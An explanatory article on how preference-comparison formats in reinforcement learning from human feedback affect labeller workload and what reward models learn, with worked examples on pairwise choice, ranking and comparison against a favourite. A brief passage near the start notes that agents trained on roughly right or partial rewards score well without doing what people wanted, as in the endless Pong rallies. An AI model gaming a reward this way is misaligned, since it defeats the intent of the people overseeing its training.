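# How comparison formats affect the people who label preferences for reinforcement learning

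## How people's judgements train an agent, and how their effort is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and a reward function returns a number after each action. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that earn high numbers. The reward function is easy to write for a game with a score but hard to write for most other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows what formula over the robot's sensor readings would identify a well-scrambled egg, and a formula that is only roughly right often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can still recognise a good attempt, so in reinforcement learning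 from human feedback (RLHF) they judge samples of the agent's behaviour. A second program learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Labellers, the people who do the judging, may answer hundreds or thousands of questions for a single agent. They might pick the better of two video clips, put five clips in order, or compare each new clip with the best one so far. These formats differ in what they demand of the labeller and in how much the agent can learn from each answer, so the format people find easiest may not produce the best agent.

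### The training loop

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure as an alternation between learning a reward and training on it. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, which became the standard setting, it runs like this:

1. The agent acts. Its policy, the learned rule for choosing actions, starts out random, so the earliest recordings show aimless movement.
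2. The system cuts segments out of the recordings, each one or two seconds long, and selects a pair to show. The rule for choosing is called query selection. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side and showed people the pairs on which the three disagreed most.
3. The labeller watches the two clips and says which is better.
4. The system refits the reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, so that its scores agree as well as possible with all the answers so far.
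5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model. The changed policy produces new behaviour, new segments come out of it, and the loop goes round again.

The steps overlap, so the agent does not pause while it waits for an answer. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then had them compare several hundred to several thousand pairs. Each answer took 3–5 seconds on average, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of work per task.

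Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all of the labeller's answers at the start of training, and it worked badly. A reward model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the task, and a policy that maximises this partial reward can behave bizarrely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to rallies that repeated endlessly. The labeller therefore has to keep answering questions as the agent changes, and the clips at the end of a session look quite unlike those at the start.

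Later versions get more out of each answer. In *PEBBLE* (2021), the agent starts by exploring on its own, without any reward, so that the first questions show varied behaviour. The system also rescores all of the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. The labeller still chooses between two clips.

Researchers mostly evaluate trained policies in environments that have their own scoring rule. They hide this true reward from the reward model and use it at the end to score the policy. The true reward also lets researchers replace people with simulated labellers, which are programs that look up which segment earned more and answer accordingly. Kaufmann and colleagues note that many studies of new methods rely on simulated answers. Such studies can show how much an agent learns from a format, but they cannot measure workload because a program does not get tired or bored. One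 benchmark, B-Pref, adds artificial mistakes and skipped questions to its simulated labellers, but Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that none of these were drawn from data on real people.

### From answers to scores

The Boltzmann distribution in that title is a formula that links scores to choices. With two options it is known as the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. Add up the reward model's scores over the length of segment A and call the total R_A; do the same for segment B. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers A is then

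P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. With no gap the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

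Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the labellers' answers as probable as possible. The penalty for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B, so an answer of B changes the scores more, raising B's and lowering A's. An answer of "equally good" counts as half a vote for each segment. The penalty is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so a tie moves the scores closer together.

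The formula extends to larger sets. The chance that a labeller picks one option as the best of several is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of e to the power of each option's score. If three segments have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top segment has a 67% chance of being picked. The Plackett-Luce model, commonly used for rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all and then the best of the rest. Once the top segment is picked, the second has a 73% chance of being picked over the third, so the chance that a labeller ranks all three in order of their scores is 67% times 73%, or about 49%.

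This formula assumes that people hesitate between close options and almost never go wrong when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated labellers' reliability, so they assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer. The 73% then becomes 71%, and the prediction cannot rise above 95%, however wide the gap.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a more flexible correction, which multiplies the gap by a reliability factor β. A labeller with β = 2 prefers A in the example 88% of the time, and a labeller with β = 0.5 only 62%. β is the natural place to model the effect of the format, because a format that tires or confuses people lowers their β and makes each answer less informative about the scores. The survey cites work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that β differed between types of feedback and that a good estimate of it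 improved learning. But they estimated β by having people answer questions for which the underlying scores were already known, and most real tasks offer no such questions. Lindner and El-Assady also object that most models of the labeller are static, while a real person's energy and motivation can change during the work.

### What the labeller sees in each format

**Two-way choice** (the papers call it pairwise comparison) asks the labeller to pick the better of two clips. The strictest version allows no other answer. Christiano and colleagues also let labellers say that the clips were equally good or that they were unable to compare them, and dropped the "unable to compare" answers from the data. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, some systems treat any refusal to choose as a tie, and at least one group left out the tie option because it argued that real ties are rare. Cui, Koppol and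 colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, lean towards offering a tie option, because a bare choice carries no information about how strong the preference was. A tie option spares the labeller the most annoying decisions, but it presumably also lets a labeller in a hurry avoid choosing.

In **ranking**, the labeller puts three or more items in order. They have to keep several clips in mind, or replay them, to place each one. Kaufmann and colleagues judge that a ranking can carry more information than a two-way choice but puts a higher cognitive burden on the labeller.

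**Best of several** uses the same screen as a ranking, but the labeller picks only the best item. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares the two kinds of answer with three and with five options. When the items are texts, a larger set helps with either kind of answer because the labeller reads the background once and then judges several items against it.

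**Comparison against the previous one** and **comparison against a favourite** are both two-way choices in which one of the clips is already familiar. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the clip that stays the defender and the new one the challenger. In a comparison against the previous one (sequential pairwise comparison in their terms), the defender is always the clip that arrived last, whether it won or lost. In a comparison against a favourite (root pairwise comparison), the defender is the best clip so far, and a challenger that wins takes its place. Take five segments from their own example, with true rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8 and 6 in order of arrival:

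| Question | Against the previous one | Against a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| 2 | 5 or 1 | 5 or 1 |
| 3 | 1 or 8 | 5 or 8 |
| 4 | 8 or 6 | 8 or 6 |

The next three clips in the example are worth 4, 3 and 7. Under comparison against a favourite, the labeller compares each of them with the clip worth 8, which is already familiar, and so needs to study only the new one. Twenty answers require 21 different clips in either of these formats, compared with 40 in ordinary two-way choice. Both formats also let the system infer preferences that the labeller didn't state. If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, the system also records a preference for A over C. To make this inference, Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences are consistent and that there are no ties.

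**Group comparison** asks which of two sets of segments is better. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface with two linked views. On the left, an algorithm arranges all the recorded behaviours in a circular tree chart, with similar movements on neighbouring branches. The labeller clicks on a branch to select a whole cluster, or picks out single clips. On the right, the two chosen groups play as videos, and the labeller can add, delete or move clips between them before choosing the group closer to the desired behaviour. Grey lines in the chart suggest what to compare next, and coloured lines mark comparisons already made. Instead of answering questions as they arrive, the labeller explores and sorts the behaviours, keeps track of progress and decides what to ask. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023)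 also shows the user groups of recordings instead of single pairs, arguing that groups with distinct differences are less ambiguous to compare.

In **rating**, the labeller sees a single segment and gives it a score, or simply marks it "good" or "bad". The screen is very simple, but consistency is difficult because the labeller has to remember what a 4 meant two hundred clips ago without a reminder on the screen. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

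### Four things that "easier" can mean

Workload is the mental, physical and time demand that a task places on a person. Stress is the strain the person feels while meeting that demand, satisfaction is how content they are with the way of working, and time on task is how long they spend on it. These often change together, but they don't have to. Kompatscher and colleagues describe two-way choice as easy to understand but a massive workload because there are so many questions. They also criticise it for giving people no say in what they compare. Someone labelling this way could spend a whole afternoon on it and report little stress but also little satisfaction. Someone who spent the same afternoon arranging groups of clips might work harder and enjoy it more.

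The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After the task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six scales, which can hide large differences. For example, a ranking screen that raises mental demand and lowers time pressure by the same amount would leave the average unchanged. Physical demand hardly varies between formats that all involve clicking on clips. Labellers seldom learn whether they answered correctly, so their performance ratings can reflect little more than their confidence. Frustration is the scale closest to stress, but it is only one of the six in the average.

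Cui and colleagues warn that self-reported mental load also varies hugely from person to person. They recommend combining measures of workload and usability. Usability is usually measured with the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire on how easy a system is to use and how confident people feel with it. Earlier research found that the two measures do not overlap, so together they may predict performance better than either alone.

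Many studies use only a single item, a statement or question that participants answer on a scale from one to five. It is quick, which suits studies that repeat it after every format, but the result depends heavily on the wording. Hwang and colleagues asked for one score in which a higher number meant both more satisfaction and less stress. A participant who found a format pleasant but tense cannot answer accurately, and a reader cannot tell whether a 4 reflects satisfaction or low stress.

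Seconds per answer depends on more than the comparison format. Part of it is the length of the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand the situation in very short clips, and that with longer ones the time grew roughly in line with clip length. *ResponseRank* (2025) belongs to a line of work that treats response time as a sign of how strong a preference is, with slower answers suggesting a closer call. If that is right, a format can look slow merely because its query selection picks closer pairs. Fast answers may also reflect carelessness, since crowdworkers paid per task have a reason to click quickly and think little. Answers are also hard to compare across formats, because ranking five clips takes longer than choosing between two but yields more training data. Time per label and time until the agent reaches a given standard are fairer measures, though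 harder to obtain.

Drop-out, the share of people who abandon the task, is useful because it records behaviour rather than opinion. But it is a blunt measure, because paid labellers who hate a format may still finish the task and answer carelessly. Where many do leave, the averages describe only the more patient labellers who stayed, so the worst format may score better than it should. Skipped questions are a milder form of the same signal. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people given too many options may decline to choose.

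No single measure of effort works across all formats, and Cui and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. They also note that research links higher workload to worse performance on tasks in general, but when they wrote their survey they knew of no work that had directly studied how differences in ease or mental load between ways of teaching an agent affect what the agent learns.

### Who tries which format, and in what order

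A researcher who wants to compare two formats can have every participant use both (a within-subjects design) or give each participant only one (a between-subjects design). People's scores differ widely, which favours the within-subjects design. Suppose Anna rates the workload of ranking at 70 and two-way choice at 60, while Ben, who complains less, rates them at 30 and 20. Both find ranking harder by 10 points. But if Anna had tried only two-way choice and Ben only ranking, their scores would be 60 and 30, and ranking would seem half as much work. With random assignment and enough people, these differences average out, but that may take many more participants than a laboratory can pay for.

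When everyone tries every format, the order of the formats can affect the results. Kaufmann and colleagues give several reasons why the order of questions changes people's answers. People become more accurate as they get to know the task, but they also grow tired or bored. Their preferences may shift as they see more examples, and clips they saw earlier can anchor later judgements. Practice makes whichever format comes last look better and fatigue makes it look worse, and nobody can say beforehand which effect will be larger.

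The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half of the participants start with one format and half with the other. Three formats have six possible orders, so thirty participants would allow five people per order. Averaging over the orders then cancels practice and fatigue, provided that they carry over equally in both directions. That may not hold here, because somebody who begins by ranking clips gets an overview of everything the agent can do and may find two-way choices effortless afterwards, whereas starting with two-way choices gives less of an overview to use in the ranking. A careful analysis therefore also compares the formats using only the first one each participant met, which amounts to a small between-subjects study. Hwang and colleagues compared their satisfaction scores with a paired-sample t-test, a test for scores that come from the same people, but their main text does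 not give the order in which participants met the formats.

In RLHF, unlike in most questionnaire research, the material changes while people work on it. If a participant switches to a new format but keeps the same partly trained agent, the clips show better behaviour than before, and this alone may make the questions harder or easier. A fair test restarts the agent for each format or shows everyone segments from a fixed collection. With a fixed collection, changes in the agent don't affect the workload figures, but the test doesn't train an agent.

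### Preferences that form during the questions

A comparison format may help shape labellers' preferences, although the discussion so far has assumed that it only extracts existing ones. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues cites the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the result can vary with the method of asking and over time. People also choose differently when the same outcome is described as a loss rather than a gain. The opening and ending of a video can influence a judgement more than the middle. The survey also cites a study in which preferences expressed through ratings disagreed significantly with those expressed through rankings.

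How much this matters depends on the task. When a labeller is told to reward a simulated robot for running fast, there is a right answer, and the format can only help or hinder people in finding it. Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to do a backflip, for which no true reward existed. In that task, the labeller works out what a good backflip looks like while watching the attempts. A labeller who compares every attempt with one favourite, which is meant to act as an anchor, may form a different idea of a good backflip than one who sees a new pair each time. Experiments with simulated labellers could not detect this effect, because a simulated labeller's preferences are fully set before the first question.

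Shifting preferences are a particular problem for formats that infer preferences the labeller never stated. Suppose a labeller prefers A to B, changes their mind about what matters, and later prefers B to C. The system records A over C, although the labeller might now say the opposite. Ranking has a related weakness that is harder to notice, because someone who ranks three clips cannot contradict themselves. Separate two-way choices over the same clips can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which reveals that the preference was never settled.

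## How much one answer teaches under each format

When a labeller picks the better of two clips, the system records one ordered pair. It also records derived labels, which are preferences it infers from earlier answers. Hwang and colleagues measure the gain as the number of pairs recorded per answer, which they call feedback efficiency.

When each question is a separate choice between two new clips, each answer gives exactly one label. No clip appears in two questions, so the system can't infer additional labels. The other formats give more labels per answer because they reuse clips.

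### Nine answers about ten segments

The ten segments in the example from Hwang and colleagues have true rewards of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in order of arrival. The labeller always prefers the segment with the higher reward. It is easiest to refer to each segment by its reward.

When the labeller compares each item with the previous one, the system can derive extra labels only while the rewards keep moving in the same direction. For instance, the labeller prefers both 5 and 8 to 1, but that doesn't show which of the two is better. The stretch 8, 6, 4, 3 falls steadily, so its three stated answers yield three more labels: 8 over 4, 8 over 3 and 6 over 3. The rising stretch 3, 7, 9, 10 also gives six labels in all. With the three answers at the start, the total is 15 labels.

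Comparing each challenger with the current favourite builds a tree. A challenger that loses goes directly below the favourite, and one that wins goes on top, with the whole earlier tree underneath it.

```
10
└─ 9
   └─ 8
      ├─ 5
      │  ├─ 2
      │  └─ 1
      ├─ 6
      ├─ 4
      ├─ 3
      └─ 7
```

Every segment is better than everything on the branches below it, which gives 26 labels. The last two answers supply 17 of them, because 9 gains a label over all eight earlier segments when it beats 8, and 10 then gains a label over all nine. The other 19 of the 45 possible pairs remain unknown. For example, 6 and 4 both sit directly under 8, and nobody has compared them. The preferred segment in every label was the favourite at some point, so the data describe the best segments well but the mediocre ones poorly.

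### A lucky order

Ten segments in random order give far fewer labels than this. For the favourite format, the average takes only a few lines to work out. The newest of n segments has a 1/n chance of being the best so far. If it is, it gains n − 1 labels, and if it isn't, it adds one. The average gain is therefore

(1/n)(n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) = 2(1 − 1/n)

Summed over M segments, this is 2(M − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)), as Hwang and colleagues prove. For ten segments, the formula gives about 14 labels, a little over half of the 26 in the example. The number of labels per answer approaches 2 slowly, reaching 1.57 after nine answers, 1.74 after twenty and 1.92 after a hundred. In their analysis, the count restarts each time the system updates the reward model, so short labelling sessions gain less.

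When each segment is compared with the previous one, Hwang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.39 labels per answer, or about 12 labels from ten segments. This seems slightly too low. A stretch of k segments yields a label between its two ends only if the segments get steadily better or steadily worse, which has a probability of 2/k!, or one third for three segments and one twelfth for four. Summing these probabilities over all stretches gives 12.4 labels for ten segments and about 1.44 per answer in the long run. The discrepancy already appears with four segments, whose 24 possible orders produce 90 labels in total, or 3.75 per order, whereas the published recurrence gives 3.72. The favourite format stays ahead with either figure.

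| Format, ten segments in random order | Answers | Labels on average | Labels per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two-way choices | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Against the previous one | 9 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Against a favourite | 9 | 14.1 | 1.6 |

The order of the clips matters more than the choice between these two formats. If the rewards rise from first to last, both formats lead to the same comparisons and give labels for all 45 pairs. If the rewards fall, comparing each clip with the previous one still gives all 45, but comparing each clip with the favourite gives only nine, because the first clip wins every time. Hwang and colleagues assume that the system draws clips at random from everything the agent has done. Showing clips in the order they were recorded would probably yield more labels, since an agent in training tends to improve.

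### What the labeller has to watch

When each comparison reuses a clip from the previous one, N answers need N + 1 different clips instead of 2N, so 20 answers need 21 clips instead of 40. Replays reduce the saving in viewing. A labeller who replays the old clip before every answer watches 40 clips, as many as with separate pairs, and one who replays it half the time watches about 30.

How often labellers need to replay the old clip depends on how well they know it. When they compare each clip with the previous one, they have just seen the old clip but have to learn a new one each time. If they compare against their favourite so far, they get to know it well, because it changes only two or three times over 20 answers when clips come in random order. Remembering the old clip saves less if the clips are so alike that labellers have to put them side by side anyway.

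### One click is still one click

A derived label adds no information to the labeller's stated answers. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C must also score A above C, though adding the derived label pushes the scores of A and C further apart.

Information theory offers a stricter measure. An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss, and it carries less when one outcome is likelier. Two random clips are equally likely to win, so a choice between them carries a full bit if the labeller makes no mistakes. When each new clip is compared with the favourite so far, the favourite becomes harder to beat. If the clips come in random order, the twentieth has only a 5% chance of winning, so the answer carries about 0.3 bits. For ten clips, the nine answers against a favourite carry 6.2 bits in total, while nine separate choices between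 two random clips carry 9.

The format with more labels per answer gives less information about how the clips compare, but that doesn't make it worse for training. Training aims to find behaviour that scores highly, so knowing what the best clips look like may be more useful than knowing which of two poor clips is better. Hwang and colleagues got their best agents from the favourite format, though the number of labels can't fully explain that result.

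### Building a full ranking from two-way choices

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, take the reuse of clips further. Their method, LiRE, keeps a ranked list of segments and places each new one by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. Suppose the list holds segments 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and segment 7 is added. The labeller first compares 7 with the middle segment, 4, and prefers 7. The next comparison is with 6, the middle of the segments ranked above 4, and the last is with 8. These three answers establish how 7 compares with all seven others. The labeller may also call two segments equal, which puts the new one in the other's group and ends the search.

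Ranking ten segments this way takes about 22 answers on average if there are no ties, and 25 at most. That is close to the minimum, because ten segments have 3,628,800 possible orders and identifying one of them takes 21.8 bits. The ranking gives 45 pairwise labels, or about 2 per answer, which is only slightly more than a long session of comparisons against a favourite would give. The advantage is larger for longer lists because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of questions.

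Choi and colleagues allowed 100 answers per list and measured 11.33 labels per answer, against 2.2 when each segment was compared with the previous one. Much of the 11.33 comes from ties. Their simulated labeller called two segments equal whenever their true rewards were within a set distance, so 100 answers were enough to place about 47 segments in some nine groups. Without ties, 100 answers are enough to place only about 26 segments, which gives 325 labels, or 3.3 per answer. The 11.33 also counts "these two are equal" as a label. More ties shorten the searches and produce more labels per answer, but training got worse when Choi and colleagues widened the distance that counted as a tie.

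LiRE nevertheless trained better policies than comparison against the previous one. With 500 answers, its success rate averaged 75% across eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 62% for the other format. With 1,000 answers, the rates were 83% and 67%. Both methods used the same formula to turn scores into predicted choices. This formula leaves out the usual exponentials, a change that improved results on its own. In a small test with human answers, one of the authors gave 200 answers in each format to train an agent to press a button. The agent succeeded 91% of the time with LiRE, 74% with comparison against the previous one and 43% with separate pairs. Because the only labeller had helped to invent the method, this test is weak evidence about labellers in general. Choi and colleagues did not test comparison against a favourite, and all their segments came from fixed recordings, so it is still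 unknown how LiRE would compare with that format while an agent is learning.

The LiRE paper attributes the gain to linked comparisons, which reveal how strong a preference is. If B beats A and C beats B, the gap between C and A must be larger than the gap between A and B or between B and C. Separate pairs never show this because each clip is compared with only one other. With 500 answers spread over many short lists of two answers each, LiRE did about as well as comparing each clip with the previous one. A single long list did best on both tasks tested.

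With this method, as with comparison against a favourite, each question depends on the previous answer, so several labellers cannot work on the same list at once.

### Asking for the full ranking at once

A labeller who ranks K clips in a single answer compares K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three clips, 10 for five and 45 for ten. The pairs are not independent. Ten independent choices would have 1,024 possible outcomes, but only 120 of these are consistent rankings of five clips. A ranking of five therefore carries at most 6.9 bits, compared with up to 10 bits for ten independent choices.

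The Plackett-Luce model accounts for the dependence between pairs in a ranking because it treats the ranking as a series of picks. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that, under this model, the chance of one item ranking above another is the same as in an ordinary two-way choice. Each pair's probability is therefore correct on its own, and the error comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the pairs were independent. If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, three independent choices would form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) about 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

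The error seems to matter little in practice. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) fitted rewards both ways and found that splitting the rankings into pairs took less computation and worked slightly better. Choi and colleagues also got better results from pairs in most cases.

The main result of Lee and colleagues concerns how much a longer ranking is worth. They bound the suboptimality gap, which is the true reward that the learned policy loses compared with the best possible one. If the labeller gives T answers and each ranks K options, the gap shrinks at least as fast as

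d / √(T × K)

where d is the number of features that describe an option. This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a term that fades as answers accumulate. T and K enter the formula in the same way, so going from two options to five is worth 2.5 times as many answers. Counting pairs would have suggested ten times as many. They also prove that no method can shrink the gap faster than d / (K√T), which leaves room for a gain of up to about six times. Earlier guarantees had grown worse as K increased, although a longer ranking contains more information. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the algorithm picks the options it is most unsure about.

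In the experiments, performance improved steadily as the sets grew from two options to ten on artificial data and from two to seven on collections of texts. A program following the Plackett-Luce model did all the ranking, so the experiments did not test the theory's assumption that people rank ten items as carefully as two.

Much of the benefit comes from completing the ranking, not just from seeing more clips. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* reports an experiment with 25 questions on a driving task and a moon-landing game, in which full rankings taught the reward faster than picking only the best option. Ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five. Picking the best of five gives more pairwise comparisons, four against three, but the two answers carry similar amounts of information, 2.3 bits for the best of five and 2.6 for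 the ranking of three. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) compares the same two kinds of answer in theory and leaves open the intermediate cases, such as when the labeller names only the top few.

### What pairs cannot reveal

Rankings can also separate groups of people who want different things. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the shelf above holds cooked meals and the one below holds toys, and people disagree about where the banana should go. Suppose half of the labellers rank the shelves A, B, C, the other half rank them C, B, A, and the data don't record who answered. Two-way choices would split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if the labellers had no preference. Rankings would reveal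 the two groups, because only two of the six possible orders would appear.

Real labellers are less regular than this, so the guarantee needs longer lists. Myers and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that rankings of K items are enough to recover M different reward functions if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, so six items are enough for two reward functions and eight are enough for up to six. In their user studies, 50 people ranked sets of six clips. The studies compared ways of choosing the clips. They didn't compare rankings with two-way choices, so they don't measure how much the longer format helped or burdened people. Myers and colleagues warn that rankings might take too much time when there are many reward functions to tell apart.

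Mixed groups of labelers are as risky for derived labels as shifting preferences are, because the system may combine two people's answers into a preference that neither holds.

### One wrong answer

Hwang and colleagues assume no ties, contradictions or mistakes in their counting. Mistakes do the most visible damage. In the ten-segment example, if the labeller compares the favourite 8 with the challenger 3 and clicks on the wrong clip, segment 3 becomes the favourite. The system then places it above all six earlier segments, which is wrong for 8, 6, 5 and 4. Segment 7 arrives next and correctly beats 3, but the system also places it above everything below 3, including 8, which adds a fifth wrong label. The top of the tree is correct again only after 9 and 10 take over.

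One mistake produced five wrong labels, where separate two-way choices would have produced one. It also raised the total from 26 labels to 37, because a wrongly chosen favourite is easier to beat and each new winner is labelled as better than everything before it. The session with the mistake therefore scores higher on labels per answer.

Comparing each item with the previous one has the same weakness. If the labeller wrongly prefers 1 to 8 at the third question, two stretches join and six labels come out wrong. Mistakes on close calls do much less harm. Someone who prefers 7 to the favourite 8 creates only one wrong label, since 7 really is better than everything else it has been placed above. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of that mistake is 27%, while the chance of picking 3 over 8 is less than 1%. The danger therefore comes from random clicks, which Christiano and colleagues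 allowed for in one answer out of ten.

Choi and colleagues tested this by reversing up to 30% of the simulated answers. LiRE's performance fell less than that of separate pairs, and on one task LiRE did better with 30% of answers reversed than separate pairs did with none reversed. A new segment is included in many labels, so the correct labels may outweigh the wrong ones. However, randomly reversed answers don't reproduce the effect of a labeller who makes the same mistake every time. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the ranking itself as uncertain during training.

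Ties cause a subtler problem, because a person may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer C to A. Two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. LiRE assumes that this doesn't happen, but its own simulated labeller can behave this way. The labeller treated segments as equal when their rewards differed by less than 12.5, so with rewards of 100, 110 and 120, the middle segment ties with both of the others, but the outer two do not tie with each other. If LiRE compares both outer segments with the middle one first, it puts all three in one group. Forbidding ties makes people guess on close calls, and the system then derives further labels from those guesses. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) discusses Davidson's 1970 statistical formula for "no preference" answers, but the formula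 does not make those answers consistent with each other.

### How much dependence costs

Hwang and colleagues recognise that derived labels are not fresh evidence, and they try to calculate the cost. They link two labels whenever one depends on the other and call the largest number of links from any label Δ. The difference between the reward model's error on its training labels and its error in general then grows with

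√((Δ + 1) / number of labels)

This bound shrinks with more labels and widens with more dependence. For T sessions of M segments each, they show that Δ is at most about 2M − 3 when segments are compared against a favourite, and at most about 2 + ln(1 + M × T) when each is compared against the previous segment. Because M is fixed, only the second limit grows as T increases, so they conclude that the favourite format converges faster than the previous-segment format and at the same rate as separate pairs.

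That holds for an unlimited number of sessions. With 100 sessions of 21 segments each, the formulas give a Δ of about 10 when each segment is compared with the previous one and 39 when it is compared with a favourite. The bound is therefore better for comparison with the previous segment, and the order would reverse only after billions of sessions. This means the theory doesn't explain why the favourite format did better in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. They expect that a tighter bound exists and leave it to future work.

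They also prove that the reward model fits its training labels faster when there are more of them. In the proof, the number of training steps is the number of labels divided by the batch size, so more labels mean more steps. A system with fewer labels could also take more steps by going over them again.

### Labels are not effort

None of these counts reflects how hard each answer is, which is where the formats differ most. The more informative answers often take more thought. Late in a session, a favourite usually beats its challenger by a wide margin, so the labeller can answer at a glance, but the answer carries little information. LiRE's search instead closes in on the new segment's nearest neighbours, so the last question about each segment tends to be a close call, perhaps against a clip the labeller last saw forty questions ago.

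This count treats a ranking as one answer, however long it takes. If the guarantee of Lee and colleagues is a fair guide, ranking five clips teaches as much as two and a half two-way choices. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took about four seconds per choice. At that pace, a labeller would have to rank five clips in under ten seconds to teach more per minute by ranking than by choosing.

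## The experiment on comparing against a favourite

The idea of comparing each attempt with the best one so far comes from swarm robotics, the study of large groups of small robots. An expert who wants a swarm to explore a building can't easily work out what reward each robot should earn, or show the right behaviour by steering one of them. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against all the earlier ones. The ranking soon becomes laborious. In a maze test, the robot demonstrated 39 policies on average before it reached the goal.

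A year later, in *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers reduced the expert's task to saying whether each new attempt by the program was better than the best so far. A yes or no carries little information, so the choice of attempt matters. For each of the many scoring rules that fit the expert's answers so far, the program takes the score of the new attempt or of the current best, whichever is higher. It looks for the attempt that gives the highest average of these scores. An attempt that doesn't beat the current best under any rule can't raise this average. The test problems were driving a car up a mountain and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. On both, about 15 answers were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's own demonstration.

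*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) claims that this format is easier on people. The user either sees two demonstrations at every step, or sees one and compares it with their memory of the best earlier one. Akrour and colleagues tested only the version that relies on memory, "as it is less demanding for the user". They didn't measure how demanding either version was, and they left comparing the two to later work. They may have been wrong, since remembering a long demonstration could be harder than watching it again. Nearly all the tests in these three papers used a formula in place of the expert anyway.

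Hwang and colleagues finally tested this format with people in 2023. Unlike the older version, theirs has labellers compare short segments instead of whole demonstrations, draws challengers at random, and adds derived labels to the stated ones.

### Thirty-five people and a cheetah

Each participant trained a simulated cheetah to run as fast as it could. Five of the 35 started from scratch and gave 200 answers. The other 30 started with a policy and a reward model that the researchers had already trained on simulated answers, and gave 20 answers to fine-tune them. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with each format from one to five.

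| | Separate pairs | Against the previous one | Against a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction | 2.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 |
| Reward when trained from scratch, compared with separate pairs | – | +38.6% | +47.7% |

Both new formats also beat separate pairs in the fine-tuning experiment, though Hwang and colleagues give the figures only in their supplement. Participants said it was convenient to compare a clip with the one they liked most. The researchers conclude that comparison against a favourite is the least burdensome format and trains the best agent.

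The description is unclear about which clip counts as the favourite. In most of it, the favourite is the clip that has won the labeller's comparisons. But one formula defines it as the clip that the current reward model scores highest, which early in training could be a clip the labeller has already rejected. If the software followed the formula, some participants were comparing challengers with a clip that wasn't their favourite.

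### What the satisfaction scores can support

Hwang and colleagues describe the experiment on their project page as a comparison of stress levels, but they did not measure stress separately. The survey item combined stress with satisfaction, and the comparison format could easily affect the two differently. Waiting for a challenger to beat your favourite is both appealing and tense, while judging separate pairs might be dull but relaxing. The rise from 2.20 to 3.93 shows that people liked one way of working better. "Least burdensome" is a claim about workload, which the experiment did not measure, and the main text gives no answer times.

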